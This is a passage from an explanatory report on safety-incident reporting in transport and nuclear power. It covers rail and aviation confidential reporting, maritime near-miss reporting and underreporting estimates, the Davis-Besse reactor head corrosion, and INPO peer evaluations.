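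The programs reply that reports can reveal a widespread hazard even if they can't show how often it occurs. A 2012 review by RSSB supports this. It listed ten recurring risks to the rail workforce, of which nine had come up in CIRAS reports, six in accident investigations and four in inspections by the rail regulator. But RSSB was running CIRAS at the time, and hundreds of reports on many subjects were likely to touch on most broad categories.

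Trends also depend on how analysts classify reports. If one analyst attributes a missed signal to fatigue and another to training, an apparent rise in fatigue may only reflect a change of analyst. The usual test is for two analysts to code the same reports separately and compare results. The Strathclyde team developed its categories from drivers' accounts and published papers on the coding system in 2002 and on reliable qualitative data in 2005. The university's account of this work does not include a figure for how often analysts agreed. Even a high figure from those years would be weak evidence that the data are coded consistently today, because the researchers had built the system themselves and CIRAS changed the categories substantially after 2008.

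The critics are right that reports to CIRAS and CHIRP are a poor measure of whether transport is getting safer, but a single report exposed the loophole in the speed rules.

### Whether companies can answer without acting

Companies that belong to CIRAS agree to give each report a considered response. Unions valued this from the start because other reporting systems didn't oblige the employer to answer. But a company can respond with an explanation and change nothing. CIRAS's *Representatives' Handbook* (2016) tells company staff that a response which "allays the reporter's concern" can build trust. A reassuring letter may allay that concern as effectively as a repair.

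The best outside evidence dates from around 2003, when the industry's safety body hired a market research company to interview more than 70 rail staff. The staff never doubted that CIRAS kept names secret, and they found it useful for shaming some companies into action. They were less convinced that it could get an acceptable response or a tangible improvement. The figure of one half for 2011–12 is consistent with these doubts, although some reports will have been mistaken or about problems the company was already fixing.

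Company representatives are happier. Of the 318 who answered the 2025 survey, 79 percent said CIRAS helped raise concerns their company might otherwise miss, and 99 percent thought their company dealt well with concerns. But they are responsible for the replies, and 62 percent accepted that staff might see things differently.

CHIRP can sometimes get a regulator to press the company. After it passed on concerns about fatigue and rosters, CAA inspectors looked into them and some airlines changed their policies. At sea, CHIRP has no official link with any flag state and has to rely on persuasion. It approached 15 flag states during 2024–25 and reports that action followed in all but two cases, but the action may be only a promise to speak to shipowners, as with the superyachts.

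CHIRP doesn't publish the share of its reports that lead to a change. It began tracking these changes only late that year and had noted three examples, all in aviation. In one, an airline gave crews more time between reporting for duty and leaving the stand, because delays in the terminal were making them rush.

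## Near-miss reporting in merchant shipping

CHIRP Maritime receives reports of a few hundred events at sea each year. Crews report far more to their companies, because the International Safety Management (ISM) Code requires it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, wrote the Code after disasters such as the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Investigators had traced these disasters mainly to human and organizational failings. The Code took effect in 1998, and OSHwiki's *Safety management in shipping* dates its full implementation to July 2002.

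### What the ISM Code requires

Section 9 of the Code requires each company to have procedures for crews to report accidents, hazardous situations and non-conformities to it. The company must then investigate them, analyze them and correct the cause. IMO's *ISM Code* (2018) defines a non-conformity as a situation in which objective evidence shows that someone has not met a requirement. If an auditor finds that a company isn't implementing part of the Code, that is a major non-conformity and the company must correct it immediately.

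In 2008 IMO issued guidance on near misses. Judging by the summary in *Near-Miss reporting* (2017), a circular from the consultancy Prevention at Sea, the guidance defines a near miss in the usual way and lists the minimum information a company should collect. Germany's flag authority, Deutsche Flagge (2009), used it to draw up a list of twelve steps for companies. The steps include investigating in depth any near miss that is likely to recur or could have been severe, telling the person who reported it what the company is doing, sending the results to a wider audience, and checking later that the remedy is in place.

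People who report near misses in shipping have less protection than those who report to C3RS, the confidential reporting system for US railroads. IMO's *Reporting near misses* (2001) only invited governments to review their rules so that people could report without fear of reprisal.

IMO has since begun to examine whether the Code works. Its *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2026) started in April 2023 with questionnaires, interviews and an initial review of accident investigations. According to ABS's *III 12 Brief* (2026), a comprehensive revision of the guidelines for applying the Code was on an IMO subcommittee's agenda by July 2026.

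### Where a report usually stops

Suppose a deckhand sees a heavy hook swing loose and miss a colleague's head. He tells an officer or fills in a form, and the master sends the report to the designated person ashore. The Code requires every company to appoint this manager and give them direct access to top management. The office decides whether to investigate and whether to warn the company's other ships.

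*Hazard and Near-Miss Reporting* (Bhattacharya, 2019) describes how a company with more than 50 ships handled these reports. Crews recorded hazards, such as an unguarded opening, in booklets that they reviewed at a monthly safety meeting. They sent near-miss reports to the office electronically, and each quarter the office chose eight to ten to circulate to the whole fleet. Crews filed 1,844 near-miss reports in 2017, so about 2 percent were circulated.

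The Code doesn't require the company to tell other shipping companies about near misses. Governments hear about only a few. According to Hansard (2004), a UK minister told Parliament that investigators had received between 35 and 67 reports a year of hazardous incidents between vessels in UK waters from 1997 to 2003. Those figures exclude near misses involving only one ship, but they are still far below the 1,844 from a single company.

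Accident reports should go beyond the shipowner to the flag state. The interviews in *Mapping accident reporting procedures in the maritime transportation sector* suggest that they can easily fail to get that far, even in Norway, where the law makes reporting mandatory. A coastguard or traffic control center may notice a collision without being told, but nobody ashore will know about a near miss aboard ship unless someone reports it.

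### MARS and the lessons that get out

The Nautical Institute has run the Mariners' Alerting and Reporting Scheme (MARS) since 1992. Mariners send in accounts of accidents and near misses, which the institute publishes with names removed. The Nautical Institute's *MARS* promises that mariners can report fully "without fear of identification or litigation." The scheme also carries alerts that the institute condenses from official sources, so some MARS reports don't come from confidential submissions. Companies that sponsor the institute pay for the scheme.

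The reports appear every month in the institute's journal, *Seaways*, and in a free database that anyone can search. Insurers also pass them on. UK P&I Club's *MARS 267* (2015), for example, is one of a long series of bulletins on the insurer's website. In *Mariners Alerting and Reporting Scheme (MARS)*, IIMS asks marine surveyors, who inspect ships, to tell crews that the scheme exists.

In late April 2025, The Nautical Institute's *MARS Reports* listed 2,082 entries, or roughly 64 for each year of the scheme. Recent entries range from a sunken tug to a fire hose cabinet in poor condition. That total, built up over more than three decades, is only slightly larger than the number of near misses one company's crews reported in 2017. The small number is partly an advantage, because a mariner can read 64 good accounts a year. But, as with CIRAS and CHIRP, the reports can't be used to work out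 how often anything happens.

### Pooling company data: HiLo

HiLo, short for High Impact Low Frequency, uses reports that companies already hold. Shell, Maersk Tankers and the consulting arm of Lloyd's Register set it up in 2014, and it became an independent company in 2018, according to its chief executive in Lloyd's Register's *Sharing the impossible*. Much of the data is commercially sensitive, so rival companies send it to HiLo instead of to each other.

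HiLo anonymises and combines the data, then looks for patterns of small incidents that tend to come before a rare, serious one, such as an engine room fire. Each subscriber gets a risk profile of its own fleet and can see the risks across all the fleets combined, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Stopping shipping accidents before they happen*.

According to Bernhard Schulte Shipmanagement's *Minimising risk through collaboration*, HiLo has 42 subscribers with more than 3,000 ships. They supply about 10,000 records a month, of which HiLo discards about nine in ten as noise. Bernhard Schulte also credits HiLo with reducing risk between August 2017 and June 2018. However, Bernhard Schulte is a subscriber, and lower risk in HiLo's own model would not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

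Anyone can read MARS reports to learn how a particular accident nearly happened. HiLo gives its subscribers estimates of which kinds of accident a fleet is likely to have. Both miss events that crews don't report, but this affects HiLo more because its model depends on the number of events reported.

### Estimating what the records miss

Nobody has a complete list of events at sea, but two incomplete lists can give an estimate of the total. Suppose a government has 600 accidents on its list, a commercial database has 500, and 300 appear on both. The government has caught 300 of the database's 500, or 60 percent. If it catches 60 percent of all accidents, its 600 must come from a total of about 1,000. In general,

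N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of events on both, and N is the estimated total. Here N = 600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 800 different accidents, so about 200 are on neither.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, so that an accident on one list is no more likely than any other accident to be on the second. This is doubtful, because a big fire makes the news and both sets of compilers hear about it. If there were really 1,500 accidents, independent lists of 600 and 500 would share about 200. If publicity raises the overlap to 300, the formula gives a total of 1,000 and misses a third of the accidents. With this kind of dependence, the estimated total is a minimum, and each list's apparent coverage is a maximum.

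The estimate can also be too high if the government receives reports mainly about ships near home and the database mainly about ships abroad, because too few incidents will appear in both. Clerical mistakes have the same effect. A researcher who spots only 250 of the 300 matches will get an estimate of 1,200.

Psarros, Skjong and Eide (2010) applied this reasoning to Norwegian-registered tankers from February 1997 to February 2007. They compared the records of Norway's maritime authority with those of Lloyd's Register Fairplay, a commercial database. The authority had recorded at most 41 percent of the accidents and the database at most 30 percent. These figures come from *Reporting of Accidents and Incidents* (2014), which the International Chamber of Shipping and six other industry bodies submitted to IMO.

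*Underreporting of maritime accidents to vessel accident databases* (Hassel, 2010) compared the same commercial database with the records of eight national authorities for 2005 to 2009. Hassel counted only certain types of accident, such as fires, collisions and groundings, to commercial ships above 100 gross tons that were away from their berth. He matched the entries by hand and allowed the dates to differ by up to 14 days. He trusted the data from Norway, the United Kingdom and Canada most.

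| Country | Authority's list | Commercial list | On both | Estimated total | Authority's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 596 | 529 | 203 | 1,553 | 38% |
| United Kingdom | 1,428 | 401 | 229 | 2,501 | 57% |
| Canada | 722 | 608 | 454 | 967 | 75% |

For Norway, about 630 accidents, or 41 percent of the estimated total, were on neither list. The result for the United Kingdom depends heavily on the method. A formula that better handles dependence between the lists gives a total of 3,652 and reduces the authority's share to 39 percent. Hassel estimated that, on average across the eight countries, roughly half of all accidents went unreported. The 2011 article of the same title, which he published with Asbjørnslett and Hole, gives the same average.

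Underreporting could be worse worldwide. Panama, the Bahamas, Malta and several other registries never answered Hassel's requests for data, and Liberia, one of the largest, sent only general self-assessment forms. But the industry bodies presume that severe accidents are reported more reliably than minor ones, so even if half of all accidents are missing from the records, the share of sinkings missing may be smaller. *Evaluating Differences between Maritime Accident Databases* (Dugan and Utne, 2023) examines whether some types of accident are missing more often than others.

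These studies counted only accidents to ships. The industry bodies estimate that 50 to 60 percent of deaths at sea come from personal accidents such as falls, which the commercial database doesn't record. The studies also left out near misses. These leave no damaged ship or insurance claim, so crews probably report an even smaller share of them than of ship accidents.

### Why crews keep quiet

The largest survey of why crews do or don't report near misses is in Oltedal's 2011 thesis, *Safety culture and safety management within the Norwegian-controlled shipping industry*. Oltedal sent 1,574 questionnaires to 83 tankers and dry cargo ships and got 1,262 back from 76 of them. A paper in the thesis, written with McArthur, found that crews reported more often when they had better safety training, trusted one another, worked under managers who cared about safety, and heard back about earlier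 reports.

A single survey can't show which of these causes the others, and a well-run company probably does all of them. The companies also belonged to the Norwegian Shipowners' Association and took part voluntarily, so the average ship elsewhere may be worse. Still, feedback takes few resources, and workers at the US railroads said they weren't getting it.

Short contracts seem to discourage reporting. Kongsvik, Fenstad and Wendelborg studied ships that serve offshore oil platforms and found that seafarers on short-term contracts reported less, as did crews that felt more pressure to be efficient. Oltedal names crewing policy (contracts, rotation and how long a crew stays together) as the most prominent organizational influence on safety culture. Yet companies rarely treated it as a cause of accidents and mostly responded to reports by adding procedures and checklists.

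Contracts affect reporting partly because crews fear losing their jobs. *Sociological factors influencing the practice of incident reporting* is based on interviews at two shipping companies and voyages on two ships from each. Both companies had reporting policies that crews often did not follow, primarily because of this fear. The sample is small, but a researcher who lives on board for weeks is well placed to see how practice differs from policy. Fear also affects what crews choose to report. Bhattacharya's review of earlier research found that most reports were about broken equipment, injuries or problems the crew had already fixed, and few were about the crew's own professional mistakes.

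The evidence on nationality is harder to interpret. On ships in Denmark's international register, Danes have the most recorded work accidents and Filipinos the fewest. Filipinos may work more safely, or they may report less because they have more to lose. Contracts, jobs on board and language often differ by nationality, so the figures can't separate culture from job security. The ship's nationality also matters, because a company can register its ships in a country with little oversight. Greece, for example, used a narrower definition of a reportable accident than IMO's, so its records were bound to show fewer accidents than they would have under IMO's definition.

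### What happens when companies set quotas

Many companies respond to underreporting by requiring a minimum number of reports. Customers may like to see the numbers, particularly the charterers who vet tankers before hiring them. At the company Bhattacharya studied, each ship had to report at least 30 hazards and two or three near misses a month. In 2017 the company raised the hazard quota to 40 and added a financial reward for the ship that reported the most.

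| Average per ship | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards reported | 222 | 518 | 971 |
| Near misses reported | 28 | 30 | 31.8 |
| Incidents | 5.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

The quota of two or three near misses a month is 24 to 36 a year, and the average stayed in that range every year. Georgoulis and Nikitakos, whose study Bhattacharya cites, found an average of only nine a year across 129 ships. Crews at the company with the quota may have been more observant, but many of them seem to have been filing reports to meet it. Hazard reports, which earned the reward, rose to twice the new quota.

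Lamvik and colleagues, also cited by Bhattacharya, found coffee spills, rotten fruit and a complaint that there was no beef for dinner on Wednesdays in databases of mandatory reports, alongside blocked emergency exits and injuries that needed medical treatment. They also found that people invented hazards to meet the quota. Someone in the office then has to pick out the serious reports from the trivial ones.

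The company believed that more reporting led to fewer accidents, and its incidents per ship did fall by about a third. Bhattacharya concluded from his statistical analysis that the extra reports had not reduced later near misses or incidents. The timing gives his conclusion some support, because hazard reports more than doubled in 2016 while incidents hardly changed. But the data cover only three years at one company and include no fleet without a quota for comparison, so they don't show what caused the drop in 2017.

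## Passing one reactor's lesson to the others, and the failure at Davis-Besse

Many near misses at sea are never reported beyond the ship. Nuclear plants have less trouble with reporting. Their harder problem is getting staff at one plant to act on what happened at another. INPO had been passing lessons between US plants for about two decades when, in March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse (the Ohio plant where a valve stuck open in 1977) found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid. Acid had already corroded the lids at two other US plants in 1987.

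### How INPO passes on a lesson

INPO's operating experience program does what the Kemeny Commission had called for. As Pate described it in 1986, INPO collects information about events at its members' plants, analyzes it and shares the lessons. Some of its documents only describe events. The most demanding, called Significant Operating Experience Reports, contain recommendations for plants to carry out.

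INPO can check whether a plant has used a lesson when it sends a team to evaluate the plant. In the mid-1980s it evaluated plants about every 15 months, and it had completed 231 evaluations by late June 1986. That year, the teams visiting 11 plants also studied in depth how staff reviewed operating experience. That was fewer than a fifth of the 61 US plants that had loaded fuel before 1985. INPO also made 102 special visits at members' request in 1985, on subjects that included the analysis of operating experience.

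Pate, INPO's president, reported that significant events fell from 1.64 per reactor in 1981 to 0.53 in 1985. He offered the drop as proof of progress, but the figures don't measure how much of it came from shared lessons.

Camacho (2026) writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO now also monitors data from its members between visits and exchanges operating data with WANO, its international counterpart. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so INPO can get a lesson to all of them.

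Plants received many documents about boric acid, the chemical that damaged Davis-Besse. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, completed in September 2002, counts 18 INPO documents between 1981 and 2002. Most of them described how corrosive the acid is and gave examples of plants that had stayed shut longer to repair the damage. The NRC issued another 17 notices, letters and bulletins on boric acid leaks and corrosion between 1980 and early 2002. Together, INPO and the NRC issued about three documents every two years.

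### The hole in the reactor head

Davis-Besse is a pressurized water reactor. Boric acid in its cooling water absorbs neutrons, which helps operators control the nuclear reaction. The fuel sits in a steel vessel under an 80-ton lid called the reactor head. About 69 tubes called nozzles, each roughly 4 inches wide, pass through the head and hold the machinery that moves the control rods. The nozzles are made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy that resists ordinary corrosion but can crack after years in reactor water.

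When a crack goes all the way through a nozzle, water escapes, flashes to steam and leaves boric acid behind. Dry boric acid does little harm to hot steel, but tests have shown that a wet solution can corrode about 4 inches of carbon steel in a year.

The plant shut down for refueling on February 16, 2002, according to NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, and workers began inspecting the nozzles. They found cracks in several, and a contractor started machining away the damaged metal. As the machine came out of nozzle 3, the nozzle tipped sideways, which should have been impossible with more than 6 inches of steel around it. Workers looked closer and found a cavity with a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches that went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel to the stainless steel lining inside the head.

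The lining was less than a third of an inch thick, with a slight bulge and signs of cracking, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). Its designers meant it to prevent corrosion, not to hold back water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor. Backup systems should then have kept the fuel cool, but if they had also failed, GAO thought the core would probably have melted. GAO called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

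Nobody had been looking for a hole, and *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary from the US Department of Energy, attributes the discovery to chance.

FirstEnergy, which ran the plant, presented its analysis of the technical cause to the NRC in May 2002. Boric acid had corroded the head, and most of the acid had probably leaked through a long crack in nozzle 3. More may have dripped from the flanges, the bolted joints above the head that connect the nozzles to the control rod machinery. The NRC task force thought the cavity had started to form in the second half of the 1990s.

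### Where each warning stopped

The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. The main warnings failed in different ways.

| Year | Warning | What people did with it | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Boric acid corroded the reactor heads at Turkey Point in Florida and Salem in New Jersey | The NRC described both cases in notices to plants | Sent, but staff at Davis-Besse generally didn't know about it |
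| 1988 | The NRC asked plants for programs to control boric acid corrosion | Davis-Besse wrote a procedure in 1989 | Accepted but not carried out |
| 1991 | A nozzle leaked at Bugey in France | The US industry and the NRC studied the risk | Judged not urgent, and partly irrelevant to US plants |
| 1993 | An industry safety study relied on plants inspecting their heads and fixing leaking flanges | Davis-Besse treated thorough head inspections as optional | Accepted by the industry group but not carried out at the plant |
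| 1998 | Boric acid dissolved nuts on a valve at Davis-Besse itself | The plant trained staff and revised its program | Accepted but not applied to the head |
| 2001 | Nozzles at Oconee in South Carolina had dangerous cracks | The NRC asked for inspections by December 31 | Carried out six weeks late |

### Two corroded heads that people forgot

The cases at Turkey Point and Salem should have changed how engineers thought about boric acid. They had shown that deposits expected to be dry could contain wet acid, which did more damage than anyone had predicted. But staff at Davis-Besse believed that the reactor head was too hot for the acid to stay wet, so any deposits would be dry and nearly harmless.

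The NRC put details of the two cases in supplements to an information notice, which didn't require plants to do anything. In its 1988 letter, the NRC did ask plants to act, but it left out the details about reactor heads, which were the most relevant evidence.

The NRC also forgot the events at Turkey Point and Salem. Working notes in its *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) record that agency staff did not know about them. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had set up an office to look for patterns in operating experience. It closed the office in 1999 to save effort and moved the work elsewhere. By 2002 the NRC's reviews generally no longer looked for trends in failures or lessons from past events.

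Davis-Besse's operating experience program didn't cover the event reports that other plants filed with the NRC, although staff could have obtained them. The reports could have been useful because they showed that leaks around the control rod machinery were concentrated in reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, Davis-Besse's supplier. Those reactors made up fewer than a tenth of the 73 that the NRC task force studied but accounted for 9 of the 15 leak reports. Staff turnover made it harder to keep such knowledge, and 11 of the plant's 21 system engineers had less than three years' experience in the job.

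### Why the French acted on Bugey and the Americans waited

The leak at Bugey appeared during a pressure test in 1991. French regulators worried that a cracked nozzle could break off and that leaking acid could eat into the head. They required plants to remove the insulation and visually inspect the head during every refueling shutdown, and to test nozzles with electric currents, which can reveal a crack before it leaks. Plants with cracked nozzles had to be inspected so often that French operators began to replace whole heads for economic reasons.

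The US industry was less worried. In 1993 the owners' groups, through which utilities with the same make of reactor share engineering work, told the NRC that cracks would probably run along a nozzle instead of around it, so the nozzle wouldn't break off. The study for Babcock & Wilcox reactors estimated that a crack would need at least six years to get through a nozzle. If boric acid then leaked onto the head, it would need another six years to corrode the steel beyond the limits in the engineering code, and somebody inspecting for the acid would have noticed by then. The NRC largely agreed, although it reserved judgment on cracks running around a nozzle.

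Some evidence supported this view, since earlier leaks from cracked nozzles at US plants had rarely done much damage to the surrounding steel. But tests from the early 1990s cast doubt on the estimate of six years. At 4 inches a year, acid could get through the Davis-Besse head in about 20 months, less than the two years the plant ran between refuelings. Some NRC staff knew about such results, but most did not.

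Manufacturing differences gave Americans another reason to treat the French problem as foreign. A 1994 NRC technical report covered 4,181 nozzles at 67 foreign plants and listed 101 nozzles with possible cracks. It compared them with nozzles at only one US plant, Point Beach in Wisconsin, which had none. But the industry inspected two other US plants that year and found a cracked nozzle at each.

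The French had concluded that nobody could reliably predict which nozzles would crack, because cracking depended too much on small differences in the metal and how workers had finished it. The US industry kept using models to rank plants by risk. In 1996 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told the NRC that nozzle cracking was mainly an economic matter. The NRC disagreed, but the task force found no sign that the industry changed its position.

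In 1993 the NRC suggested that plants install equipment to detect very small leaks. Plants' licenses typically allowed leaks of up to 1 gallon a minute from unidentified sources, and one type of monitor could detect a leak a thousandth that size. No US plant installed such a system on its reactor head.

This lesson reached US plants in 1993, nine years before workers found the hole. Their operators received a detailed account of the Bugey crack and what the French had done about it, with a request to review their inspection programs and find additional ways to detect cracks. The account probably came from INPO, since the task force discusses it together with INPO's documents.

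### What Davis-Besse did with its own warnings

Davis-Besse could learn about boric acid from its own experience as well as from other plants. In early 1992, staff found a leak at a joint on a pipe from the reactor head. They expected little corrosion and let the joint leak until the refueling shutdown a year later. By then the acid had eaten more than an inch into the metal.

A worse case began in 1998 with a leaking valve on the pressurizer. Acid had dissolved 30 percent of one nut that held part of the valve together, 93 percent of a second and all of a third. An engineer remembered a "sand dune" of boric acid against the wall. The NRC cited the company for a violation in 1999, and the plant responded with an hour of training and changes to its corrosion program.

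The training explained that boric acid is white, so red or brown deposits mean it is corroding steel. The final test included a question on this, but some people who took the course still didn't understand it. The plant's reactor head already had rust-colored deposits on it in May 2001, when an engineer from the plant presented the lessons of the valve at an industry workshop and closed with a slide that read "May your boric acid always be white!"

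Staff had been filming the head during refueling shutdowns. They pushed a camera through small drainage holes near its base, so they could see the edges well but not the center. In 1996 the tapes showed a light dusting of boric acid, with some rust-colored deposits near one nozzle. An engineer noted that the inspection had covered only 50 to 60 percent of the head. His report stayed open for nearly three years, and the plant then closed it partly because it assumed dry acid was harmless.

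The 1998 tapes showed more red and brown deposits. In 2000 the people doing the inspection were astonished and talked about "mountains" of boron. In places, deposits filled the gap between the head and the insulation, and the camera got stuck in them.

Plant staff blamed the deposits on old leaks from the flanges above the head. This explanation was weak because they had found no leaking flanges in 1996 and only minor leaks in 1998, yet the deposits had grown. In 2000 they found leaking flanges, but the evidence at nozzle 3 was less clear. The task force found no record that anyone had seriously considered whether the nozzle itself was leaking.

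Workers washed the head with hot water in 2000, but a lot of acid remained near the center. Somebody took the equipment away after the first day without asking the engineer in charge, and workers put the head back on the reactor that same day, as the schedule required. One manager told the task force that the schedule had influenced the decision not to finish cleaning.

Larger openings would have made inspection and cleaning much easier. Davis-Besse considered adding them in 1990 but dropped the idea in 1992, reasoning that powerful cameras made them unnecessary. An engineer proposed them again in 1994, but the plant put off the work at least 11 times, mainly because of its cost.

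### Cleaning up after the leak instead of finding it

The leak also left traces elsewhere in the reactor building. From November 1998 to May 2001, staff cleaned boric acid off the air coolers 28 times. The job became so routine that the engineer responsible requested the next cleaning as soon as staff finished one. Rust and boric acid clogged filters on the radiation monitors, which were there partly to detect leaks. The monitors were out of service hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002.

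A 1995 guidebook from the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research organization, had listed fouled air coolers and high particle readings as possible signs of a small leak. Davis-Besse responded by filtering the air and moving the monitors' sampling points. It also asked the NRC to relax a license condition that could force a shutdown when monitors were out of service, and the NRC agreed in November 1999.

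Managers at first had a plausible explanation for the leakage. The plant had temporarily changed the pipework on some relief valves in late 1998, which let steam escape into the building, and leakage rose about tenfold in the last four months of that year. But after the plant reversed the change in May 1999, leakage still ran at three to five times its earlier average. This was well below the legal limit, and the plant didn't search hard for the remaining source.

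Staff had less time to search than before. Adjusted for inflation, the engineering part of the operating budget fell by almost 60 percent between 1991 and 2001, and the number of engineers fell from 218 to 123. Some problems never went into the plant's system for tracking repairs, because the person who reported a problem often had to fix it. The engineer who coordinated the boric acid program was also responsible for several other major systems.

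So the staff at Davis-Besse had learned about boric acid in several ways, including from a valve at their own plant. They applied the lesson to that valve but not to the reactor vessel head, and their managers worked mainly on keeping the plant running.

### The warning that came with a deadline

In spring 2001, inspectors at Oconee found several nozzles with cracks running around them, the type the industry had thought improbable. Such cracks are more dangerous because the nozzle can separate from the head. The NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. By the end of November, inspectors had found cracked nozzles at every other Babcock & Wilcox reactor in the country.

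FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The NRC began preparing an order to close the plant by December 31, but dropped it after the company sent more information and agreed to shut down by February 16. The task force later found that some of what FirstEnergy had told the NRC about past inspections did not match the plant's records. The task force thought the NRC might have discovered the leaking nozzles in autumn 2001 if it had looked at those records.

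GAO was harsher about the delay. The NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant, so it used its guidance for license changes and didn't document how. GAO's consultants thought the NRC had underestimated the risk, and even the NRC's estimate was above the level the agency normally accepts. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

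Even so, the Oconee warning worked better than the others. The NRC asked for a specific inspection by a set date and was prepared to shut the plant. FirstEnergy delayed, but its inspection led workers to the hole. Nobody had put comparable pressure on the plant over Turkey Point, Salem or Bugey.

### Two years shut

The company gave the NRC its findings between March 6 and 10, 2002. On March 13 the NRC told FirstEnergy that it needed permission to restart the plant, according to an NRC inspection report (2002). The NRC gave permission in March 2004, after the plant had been shut for just over two years and FirstEnergy had made considerable repairs. When GAO published its report that May, the Department of Justice and the NRC's own investigators were still looking into what the company had known.

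The task force made 51 recommendations to the NRC, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Several concerned the use of operating experience, including that the NRC check what plants had done in response to its most important letters and bulletins, and get better at collecting lessons from abroad. By 2004 the NRC had required more thorough inspections of reactor heads and improved its inspectors' training. But GAO found that the NRC had no plans to improve how it spotted plants in decline, decided on shutdowns or followed up on past incidents. The NRC rejected GAO's recommendations on the first two.

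### Checking that a plant has used a lesson

Sending a document to every plant is fairly easy, and so is proving that it was sent. Checking whether anything has changed at a plant takes longer, because somebody has to visit. The NRC and the industry repeatedly sent documents without following up with these checks.

The NRC wrote an inspection procedure in 1991 to check the corrosion programs it had asked for in 1988. It wrote another to check how plants used operating experience. It never used either at Davis-Besse, and in 2001 it canceled both because inspectors hardly used them anywhere.

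The owners' group for Babcock & Wilcox reactors had promised careful inspections of the reactor heads on its members' behalf, and the NRC relied on this. But the group didn't check whether its members did the inspections. Its former chairman told the NRC task force that each utility's representative should have made sure they were done. At Davis-Besse, staff received the group's reports for information, but nobody was required to turn the promises into tasks, and one engineer had never read the reports.

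Checks that did take place could also be falsely reassuring. The NRC had audited the corrosion programs of ten plants, including Davis-Besse, and published the results in 1990. The auditors read documents, talked to staff and toured the areas they could enter. They rated the Davis-Besse program satisfactory but recommended formal training for inspectors and written records of inspections. The NRC didn't return to check whether the plant had followed these recommendations, and the plant later had no evidence that it had.

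Davis-Besse's own quality auditors did worse. After the 2000 shutdown, they praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the head based on a written report, without having looked at the head, watched the cleaning or seen the videotapes. The NRC's senior inspector at the plant learned about the deposits that spring but didn't follow up or tell his supervisor.

INPO's teams had a better chance of spotting the problem than most outsiders, since they include people who run reactors. If INPO was still visiting plants about as often as in 1986, its teams went to Davis-Besse several times while the hole was growing. The task force mentions outside reviews that noted the plant's long history of leaks and the corroded valve, but doesn't attribute them to INPO. The reviewers didn't connect these problems with the clogged filters and fouled coolers.

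A visiting team could not easily have inspected the head, which is radioactive, lies under insulation and is accessible only when the reactor is shut down. But it could have asked for the recordings from 1996, 1998 and 2000, watched them in order and seen the rust-colored deposits spread.

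## Inspection by peers and pressure among chief executives

An INPO team can grade a plant and explain the grade in person to the company's chief executive, but it can't fine the plant or order it to shut down. If nothing improves, INPO can go to the company's board of directors. INPO took all these steps at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose operators slept in the control room, but the company's leaders resisted for about two years.

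### How an evaluation works

INPO described its current methods in January 2025 in a chapter it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. It makes a major visit to each US plant about every two years. It alternates full peer reviews, carried out to WANO's requirements, with smaller site visits.

A full review team has about 18 to 25 people, including INPO employees, utility staff on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months, and people who leave their own plants just for the visit. Staff on loan make up about a third of INPO's technical staff, and INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. The basic team for a smaller visit has four members, one of them from another company, but INPO sends more people if the plant is doing badly.

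The team compares what it sees with written standards called performance objectives and criteria. INPO draws these up with its members, and they cover 15 areas. Reviewers look at operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, training and other work. They watch control room crews handle simulated emergencies and, where they can, watch refueling shutdowns, startups and fire drills.

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, but in January 1988 the NRC received some of INPO's papers about the Peach Bottom plant. INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written a long letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, and asked the company to show it to the regulator. Austin, the company's president, forwarded the letter with some of INPO's field notes (Austin 1988).

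A page of an evaluator's notes from December 1985 begins with the standard that managers and supervisors should monitor and improve the plant's work. The evaluator found that they weren't involved enough in the daily watching and coaching of staff, and noted a related finding from 1984. He recommended that they observe operations and maintenance frequently. Two borrowed peers worked alongside INPO's own evaluators to assess the control room.

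At a closing meeting after the visit, INPO gives the chief executive the results, including an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The team often adds impressions it can't fully prove. After the 1984 evaluation of Peach Bottom, for example, INPO told the company that plant managers were reluctant to enforce high standards because they thought someone higher up might overrule them.

INPO monitors plants between visits and sends each plant's managers a summary twice a quarter. If INPO staff see signs of decline, they agree on a plan with the managers. The weakest plants get a recovery plan and help from other companies.

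### The first five years

INPO had less power when it started. Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, recalled that some members challenged it during its first five years. Senior executives then reviewed INPO, gave it more authority and demanded more accountability. Wallace had been a senior utility executive, and he presented this as a success story.

Peach Bottom's early record fits his account. INPO had evaluated the plant four times by the end of 1984, and many of the problems it found that year were old. Until then the company had been able to leave problems unfixed despite repeated criticism.

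### How a grade becomes pressure

INPO has a written policy for members that are unresponsive, have persistent problems or can't resolve a serious safety issue. INPO's chief executive first approaches the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. If that fails, INPO may suspend the company's membership. A bad grade can also make insurance more expensive.

The evidence for these and other forms of pressure varies:

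| Step | Who documents it |
|---|---|
| The chief executive hears the grade in person | INPO, in the NRC report; Pate's letter |
| INPO returns sooner or more often after a low grade | INPO, in the NRC report; Pate's letter |
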